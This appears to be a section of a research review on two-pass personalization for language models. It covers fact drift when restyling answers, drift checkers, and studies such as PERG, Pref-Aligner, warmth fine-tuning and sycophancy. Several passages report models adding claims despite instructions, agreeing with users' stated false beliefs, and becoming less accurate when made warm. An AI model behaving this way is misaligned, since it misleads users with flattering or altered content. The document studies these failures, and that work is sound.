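*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used two models to check whether test questions still contained the necessary information after a model had rewritten them in a persona's style, and treated an example as uncertain when the two disagreed. In a two-pass system, disagreement could trigger the fallback. If two checkers had the rates assumed earlier and made independent mistakes, together they would catch 96% of the drifted answers and wrongly reject 9.75% of the sound ones. The share of shown answers that had drifted would fall from 2.3% to 0.5%, and 18.4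 of every 100 users would get the fallback instead of 12.5. If the second checker missed exactly the same drift as the first, the share would stay above 2% and the extra rejections would all be mistakes.

A second checker from another company is more likely to be independent of the first, but this isn't guaranteed. Fox and colleagues repeated two of their judge designs with a Gemini model, which scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content but only 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. Language models in general seem to be weak at detecting omissions, so adding more of them won't solve the problem.

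### When the wording moves the verdict

Checking a restyled claim against the neutral answer is a form of claim verification, in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording a claim changes that decision in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* They used sentences from scientific papers, each paired with the table or figure that supports it and with an altered version that refutes it. A model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrote the sentences to correct the grammar, improve the fluency, match a conference's style, impress reviewers, or sound more cautious. In two further versions, it inserted one word, either a cautious one such as "roughly" or a decorative one such as "notable". The prompts told it not to change the facts.

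Eleven open-weight models from five families then judged every claim ten times, and Wu and colleagues took the share of "supported" verdicts as the model's confidence. Accuracy mostly held steady, and fewer than 15% of verdicts flipped in most conditions. But the cautious rewrites raised all 11 models' confidence, by 0.02 to 0.06 when the evidence supported the claim and by 0.02 to 0.09 when it refuted the claim. A single cautious word raised every model's confidence in refuted claims by 0.01 to 0.04. Rewriting to impress reviewers lowered six models' confidence in supported claims. Verdicts rarely flipped because the models were usually almost certain already, so verdicts on borderline claims should flip more easily. In one extreme case, a cautious rewrite raised a model's "supported" verdicts from zero in ten to nine in ten.

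Some of the confidence shifts are reasonable, since "approximately 46.6%" is true in more situations than "46.6%". Wu and colleagues therefore flagged every rewrite that put a hedge directly before a number, a unit or a comparison. The rule flagged 26.3% of the cautious rewrites and 22.9% of the rewrites with one cautious word, but fewer than 10% in every other condition. In a check on one model, the confidence shifts remained after they removed the flagged rewrites.

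Four of the researchers also compared samples of the rewrites with the originals, and in 18.2% of their judgments the meaning had changed. For the two cautious conditions they read only rewrites that the rule had not flagged, so the true share is probably higher. They judged that 21.9% of these had changed the meaning. If all the flagged ones had too, the share for those conditions would be about 42%, even though the prompt forbade changes to the content. Individual judges found a change in anywhere from 4.7% to 32.7% of cases, so a developer who reports that a checker catches 80% of drift should say who decided what counts as drift.

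These experiments used images as evidence, while a checker in a two-pass system would compare two texts. If the effect carries over, a restyler told to retry because "the neutral answer doesn't support 6% fewer colds" could answer with "maybe around 6% fewer colds". The claim would still be wrong, but the checker would be slightly more likely to accept it. The complaint should therefore quote the neutral claim and ask the restyler to restore it, as the auditor's repair guidance in PERPL's pipeline can.

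A check can also miss changes in confidence, depending on how it defines "same meaning". Wu and colleagues told their judges to treat "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as equivalent, and Isley and colleagues gave similar instructions to the judge of their receptive rewrites. These instructions suited the studies, but a run-time check that copied them would miss softened warnings.

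### Which check catches which change

A checker can also miss drift by testing only one direction. *Evaluating LLM Personalization via Semantic Constraint Verification* (2026) requires a personalized response to entail the factual answer. This effectively tests coverage but not support, so a response that keeps every claim and adds an invented one passes. A check that looks only for contradictions is weaker than either test, because omitted claims, and often added ones, don't contradict the original answer.

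The table gives the likely result of each check for the three planted changes in the vitamin D answer.

| Check | "6% fewer colds" | "Small but real" | Dose warning moved to the end, in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the numbers | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Look for contradictions | May miss | Probably catches | Misses |
| Support | Catches | Catches | Misses |
| Coverage | Catches | Catches | Misses |
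| Compare certainty on a named claim | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| PERPL's fidelity audit | Catches | Catches | Misses |
| Compare each warning's position | Misses | Misses | Catches |

The entries for "6% fewer colds" assume that the checker knows the difference between odds and counts.

PERPL's auditor should flag the phrase "small but real" because its instructions cover lost uncertainty and overstated evidence. It would pass the relocated warning because Wen and colleagues allow rewrites to change emphasis. The table has no row for Identity-Robust Generation because the result would depend on its verification prompt, which is unpublished.

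The change to the warning is the easiest to repair. The neutral answer puts the warning before the other reasons to take vitamin D, and a program that has matched the claims in the two answers can check whether the restyled answer does too. If it doesn't, the restyler only has to be asked to move one sentence and take it out of the brackets.

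## Two passes compared with one

A two-pass system needs at least one extra model call and takes longer to answer, so it has to outperform one-pass personalization by enough to justify both. Okite and colleagues made the most direct comparison, running the two designs on the same 7,208 multiple-choice questions.

### The PERG test

The PERG test pairs each question with a preference about how the user likes answers presented. The questions come from TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects. GPT-4o mini was told to propose preferences that wouldn't change the correct answer, such as a liking for concise answers or practical examples, and one of the researchers chose which to keep. A model that answers correctly without the preference but wrongly with it has therefore made a mistake, because the correct answer is the same in both cases.

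PERG scores a model on the questions it got right without any preference:

- The breakage rate is the share of these questions that the model gets wrong once it has the preference.
- Alignment failure is the share for which the answer doesn't follow the preference.
- Robustness error is the share for which the answer is wrong, ignores the preference, or both.

Suppose a model gets 80 questions right without a preference. When given a preference, it gets 8 of them wrong, and 7 of the 80 answers ignore the preference, including 3 of the wrong ones. Breakage is 8/80, or 10%, alignment failure is 7/80, or 8.75%, and robustness error is 12/80, or 15%.

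GPT-4o mini also judged whether answers followed the preference by comparing answers written with and without it. On a sample of 200, its judgments closely matched the majority vote of four of the researchers (Cohen's kappa 0.85).

With one pass, GPT-4.1 gave wrong answers to 5.0% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, Llama 3.3 70B to 5.6% and Mistral-7B to 26.3%. In one case, a model correctly answered that a university is where you have to carry books all day. When told that the user disliked uncreative responses, it chose "large city" and invented a book-loving superhero. On TruthfulQA, preferences for context and examples turned more correct answers into wrong ones than preferences for clarity did. Okite and colleagues suspect that asking for context and examples makes models overthink short questions.

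Prompting models to reason step by step, or giving them examples of good answers, didn't reliably help because it reduced some errors and increased others.

### Answering first and editing afterwards

Pref-Aligner uses one model in two roles. The first agent gets only the question. The second gets the question, the first agent's answer and the user's preference. It is told to adjust the answer without answering the question again, and to return the answer unchanged if the preference is irrelevant.

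The table gives the results as percentages, with one pass on the left of each arrow and Pref-Aligner on the right.

| Model | Breakage | Alignment failure | Robustness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.6 → 1.1 | 4.4 → 5.6 | 9.0 → 6.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.8 → 3.7 | 3.2 → 3.6 | 12.6 → 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 → 12.5 | 7.6 → 7.0 | 20.9 → 18.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 17.3 → 14.9 | 12.9 → 5.3 | 26.1 → 18.9 |
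| Mistral-7B | 26.3 → 30.9 | 12.4 → 4.2 | 33.8 → 33.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4 → 2.4 | 7.2 → 26.1 | 20.5 → 27.4 |
| Janus-7B | 21.9 → 5.2 | 19.5 → 87.4 | 34.6 → 88.9 |

The paper's main text covers the first four models, and robustness error fell for all of them. The other three, covered in an appendix, weaken the overall result. Qwen3-8B and Janus-7B kept nearly all their right answers but often failed to apply the preference. Janus-7B is a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow user preferences, but that training evidently didn't prepare it to edit an existing answer to fit them.

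Two passes have a larger advantage when the profile is more realistic. When Okite and colleagues hid the relevant preference among five irrelevant ones, Llama 3.3 70B failed to follow it 15.9% of the time in one pass and 5.7% with Pref-Aligner. Its robustness error was 20.9% in one pass and 6.8% in two. A model seems to choose the right preference more easily when it doesn't have to answer the question at the same time.

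Self-critique, another prompting method, helps test whether the gain comes merely from making a second call. The model answers with the preference in its prompt, then criticises and rewrites its answer in a second call. Llama 3.3 70B's robustness error was 9.0% in one pass, 8.7% with self-critique and 6.5% with Pref-Aligner. Pref-Aligner also beat self-critique for Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral, though not for Mistral-7B. For the three models where Pref-Aligner did better, writing the first answer without the preference probably accounts for most of the improvement.

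### Problems with the comparison

Breakage counts the right answers that a preference destroys and leaves out the wrong answers that it happens to correct. Any change to a prompt will flip some borderline answers in both directions. PERG has a fourth measure, performance variation, from which the corrections can be worked out. It is the share of questions answered correctly in only one condition, among those answered correctly in at least one. If *b* is breakage and *v* is performance variation, the number of right answers with the preference, relative to the number without it, is

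(1 − b) / (1 − v) − b

For Llama 3.3 70B in one pass, *b* is 0.056 and *v* is 0.098, so the result is 0.944/0.902 − 0.056, or about 0.99. For every 100 right answers, the preference turned 5.6 wrong and added 4.7 new right ones, so total accuracy hardly changed. The table shows the formula's results for the four models in the main text.

| Model | Right answers in one pass, per 100 without a preference | Right answers with Pref-Aligner |
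|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 99 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95 | 97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99 | 91 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 94 | 90 |

By this count, Pref-Aligner made answers more stable but not more accurate overall, and two of the four models did worse with it. The paper doesn't report these totals, which are correct only if both measures cover the same questions. Stability is still valuable, because corrections that depend on a user's preferences are a matter of luck, and a user who likes practical examples should get the same facts as anyone else.

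Pref-Aligner's breakage also gives a rough measure of fact drift. The models always chose the most probable next word, so the first agent's answer should be nearly the same as the answer without a preference. The second agent must then have caused most of the breakage. Llama 3.3 70B broke 1.1% of its right answers, Llama 3.1 8B broke 12.5% and Mistral-7B broke 30.9%.

The preference can't be the main cause, because the rates were almost the same when every preference was irrelevant (1.2%, 12.3% and 30.9%). In that condition the second agent only had to copy the answer, but it had to put the copy inside JSON with a short explanation of its edits. Small models may have lost or garbled the answer in the process. Skipping the second agent when no preference applies would avoid these errors.

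Some breakage may also come from answer format. Models were less likely to name an option letter when the prompt included a preference, and for 8 of 12 models the rate of answers without a usable letter rose by more than 40%. The paper's main text says that accuracy depends on extracting the letter, so a correct answer in words could count as wrong. But an appendix says that GPT-4o mini matched such answers to an option and that models were not penalized for them. If the matching worked well, format explains little of the breakage.

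The paper's figures are also inconsistent in smaller ways. The text gives Llama 3.3 70B's breakage with Pref-Aligner as 1.3%, but both tables that report it give 1.1%. The average improvement is 25% in the abstract but 20% in the introduction. The four robustness errors in the main text fell by about 29% on average, excluding the three models in the appendix.

Multiple-choice questions are also a poor substitute for what an assistant writes. Only the chosen letter is scored, so a restyler could drop a condition, add a claim or remove every hedge from the explanation without changing the score. Okite and colleagues ran one test on longer answers, in which Llama 3.1 8B solved problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Pref-Aligner cut breakage from 23.8% to 9.4% and alignment failure from 46.6% to 7.6%. This supports the design on a harder task, but each problem still has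 a single final answer to check. The performance variation of 17.6% in that test implies that the second agent also corrected about as many answers as it broke. It was apparently solving some problems again, which its prompt forbids.

The models are also old. The strongest was GPT-4.1, from 2025, and breakage was generally lower for larger models. A current model would probably lose fewer answers in one pass, leaving fewer for a second pass to save. GPT-6 Astra's faithful rewrites in the tests of PERPL suggest that a current model would also be better at restyling answers.

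### Restyling for a high-school student and a PhD

Zhang and colleagues tested the optional last stage of Identity-Robust Generation, the restyling with a check and a fallback, on two kinds of reader. The user had either a high-school education or a PhD, and the questions came from TruthfulQA, MMLU-Pro and AmbigQA. They compared three systems:

1. The model answers with the user's education in the prompt and no request to adapt.
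2. The model answers with the education in the prompt and an instruction to adapt the style.
3. The model answers the cleaned question, and a restyler adapts only the presentation of that answer.

To measure style, they calculated the Flesch–Kincaid grade level of the answers for each reader and took the difference. The grade level estimates how many years of schooling a text requires:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

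If the high-school version scores 9 and the PhD version 14, the difference is 5. The measure ignores the sign, so a system that wrote the harder text for the high-school student would get the same score. The measure also leaves out tone and examples, which a restyler is also supposed to adapt.

Personalization bias (PB) is the average distance of each identity's score from the mean, and it measures whether the substance of an answer depends on the reader. One pass without a style instruction produced high PB and, except on TruthfulQA, little difference in reading level. Adding the instruction widened the difference in reading level but raised PB on TruthfulQA and AmbigQA. The two-pass system adapted the reading level substantially and kept PB low on all three benchmarks. The important comparison is with the one-pass system that includes the style instruction, because a developer would build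 that system to get the same adaptation from a single call.

However, a low PB doesn't show that the restyler preserved the neutral answer, because PB compares only the readers' total scores. If restyling lowered accuracy from 80% to 70% for both readers, PB would be zero. In the vitamin D example, a restyler that told both readers the effect was "small but real" would mislead them equally, and PB would still be zero.

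On TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro, the model had to give an option number and a brief reason, but accuracy depends only on the number. Restyling mainly affects the reason, so the scores miss further drift there.

A better test would compare each restyled answer with its own neutral answer and count the differences separately for each reader. Okite and colleagues' breakage rate makes this comparison for final answers, and support and coverage make it for individual claims.

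### How much harm one pass does

A second pass has little to fix if a profile seldom damages an answer. The published evidence on this is mixed, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers put in the profile.

In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave three models long histories of a user's conversations and asked factual questions that the histories had no bearing on. Across four ways of supplying the history, between 8.8% and 40.4% of the answers were right. Accuracy fell further as they put more of the history in the prompt.

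These numbers overstate the danger in ordinary use. The researchers searched for factual questions that resembled each user's past conversations, so that the history would be as misleading as possible. The prompts also told the models to answer from the chat history or a summary of it, but the history didn't contain the answer, so a model that followed the instruction was bound to fail. The main results don't include a score for the same models without any history, which is the baseline a two-pass system would have to match.

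The same paper suggests roughly what that baseline would be. Sun and colleagues used a probe to examine the model's internal activations and subtracted the history's effect when the history seemed to be distorting a factual answer. This raised accuracy on the factual questions to between 58.0% and 85.6%. The models probably knew most of the answers but failed to give them because of the prompt.

Their correction is also an alternative to two passes. With the version that performed best overall, Llama 3.1 8B, given a summary of the user's history, scored 75.2% on factual questions, up from 17.2%, and 46.4% on questions about the user, down from 47.2%. A first pass without the profile can't answer questions about the user. But the correction needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models don't usually provide. Subtracting the history's effect also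 requires running the model on the question without the history, so the correction still needs some extra computation.

A further experiment simulated learning, with small models as students asking questions of larger models as teachers. The students' final answers were 10.5% less accurate on average when the teacher had a user's chat history. However, the teacher without the history was prompted to give a detailed, step-by-step explanation for a beginner, while the teacher with it was prompted to give a concise answer based on that history. The shorter explanations could account for some of the gap.

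A requested tone can make answers less accurate even without a profile. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had a model rewrite replies from real conversations more warmly while keeping the same content, then trained five models on the results. The warm models made more mistakes on trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medical questions. The average increase was 7.43 percentage points, although the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30, and it rose to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Training two of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies caused little or no loss of accuracy, so the extra mistakes probably came from the warmth rather than from training in general.

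For a personalized assistant, the relevant result is the one Ibrahim and colleagues got by asking for warmth only in the system prompt. Errors rose by less, and less consistently, than when they trained models to be warm, but still by up to 12 points for Llama 70B and 14 for Qwen 32B when users stated false beliefs. This is a reason to let a model answer in its ordinary manner and add the warmth afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test restyling finished answers, though, so their result doesn't show that the second step is safe. When Luo and colleagues asked Gemini to rewrite doctors' replies with more empathy, it added claims.

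*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) provides the best evidence against the need for two passes. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models law and philosophy questions from MMLU-Pro and added "I strongly believe the answer is" followed by a wrong option. Half the prompts also began with a description of the user, including traits such as age, education and personality. The user's stated belief caused sycophancy with or without this description, and adding the description did not systematically make the models more likely to agree with the wrong answer.

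This result is less favourable to one-pass personalization than it looks, because the profiles consisted of random traits unrelated to the question. They contained no opinions, no earlier conversations and nothing like a supplement business, so nothing in them favoured a particular option. A two-pass system wouldn't have prevented the sycophancy either, because the wrong belief was in the question.

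Kelley and Riedl got more varied results on questions with no correct answer. An LLM judge compared answers written with and without the user description, so 50% means the description made no difference.

| Task | What the judge looked for | Share of pairs in which the personalized answer had more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 26.8% |
| Judging who was at fault in a conflict | Holding the user responsible | 50.3% |
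| Debating a user who agrees or disagrees | Openness to the user's view, with less confidence | 70.4% |

In the debates, models became less firm once they knew something about the person they were arguing with. A description of Washington, D.C. that was about as long had no such effect, so the extra text alone was not the cause. PERG has no control of this kind, so it is harder to tell how much of its breakage is due to the preferences.

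In the advice task, models were more willing to question how the user saw the problem when they had the user's profile. Kelley and Riedl explain this as a diagnosis based on the user's traits. A neutral first pass would lose that benefit, and a restyler could restore it only by changing the substance of the advice. The result may depend on the setup, because the researchers removed personal details from the questions, so the profile was the model's only information about the user.

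The case for two passes is therefore strongest when the question is factual and the profile contains opinions or conversations on the same subject, as with the supplement seller's question about vitamin D. If the profile lists only age and temperament, a strong model may answer a factual question nearly as well in one pass. For personal advice, withholding the profile can make the answer worse.

### Tokens and delay

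Two passes process more tokens than one. Suppose the question is 50 tokens long, the profile 500, the instructions for each call 200 and each answer 300. The one-pass model reads 750 tokens and writes 300. In a two-pass system, the first call reads 250 tokens and writes 300. The restyler reads 1,000 tokens (its instructions, the profile and the neutral answer) and writes another 300. A checker reads 800 tokens (its instructions and both answers) and writes a verdict of about 50.

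The comparison also assumes that each call takes half a second before its first token, every model writes 100 tokens a second, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. These figures are illustrative, but the proportions depend little on the exact speed.

| Design | Tokens read | Tokens written | Relative price | First word reaches the user | Answer complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
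| One pass | 750 | 300 | 1.0 | 0.5 s | 3.5 s |
| Two passes, no check | 1,250 | 600 | 1.9 | 4.0 s | 7.0 s |
| Two passes and a check | 2,050 | 650 | 2.4 | 8.0 s | 8.0 s |
| The same, with one failed check and a retry | 3,900 | 1,000 | 4.0 | 12.5 s | 12.5 s |

The last row assumes that the restyler also reads the checker's 50-token complaint on its second attempt.

Users will probably notice the delay before the first word more than the total time, because chat assistants normally show each word as the model writes it. The restyler can't start until it has the whole neutral answer, because it needs to know which claims to keep and which matter most. If a check has to approve the restyled answer before the user sees any of it, the system can't stream at all. The system could check that the neutral answer supports each sentence and release it straight away, but it can only check for missing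 claims at the end, when it's too late to withdraw what the user has read.

The relative cost of two passes is smaller for models that reason at length before they answer. If the first call writes 1,000 hidden reasoning tokens and the restyler writes none, two passes without a check cost about 1.3 times as much as one. The first word arrives after 14 seconds instead of 10.5.

There are several ways to reduce the cost further:

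- The restyler can return a list of replacements instead of the whole text. If the list is 60 tokens long, two passes cost about 1.4 times as much as one, and the answer is complete after 4.6 seconds.
- The system can skip the second call when nothing in the profile applies. Pref-Aligner doesn't do this, because its second agent writes out the whole answer again even when it makes no changes.
- A small trained restyler such as PERPL can write faster and more cheaply than the model that answered the question.
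- The system can store neutral answers and reuse them. A neutral answer doesn't depend on the profile, so everyone who asks the same question can share it. The restyler then makes the only new call, and the first word arrives after half a second, as in one pass.

Reusing a stored answer works best for common factual questions that need no context from earlier in the conversation, such as whether vitamin D prevents infections. A developer could have an expert review the stored answer before any user sees it.
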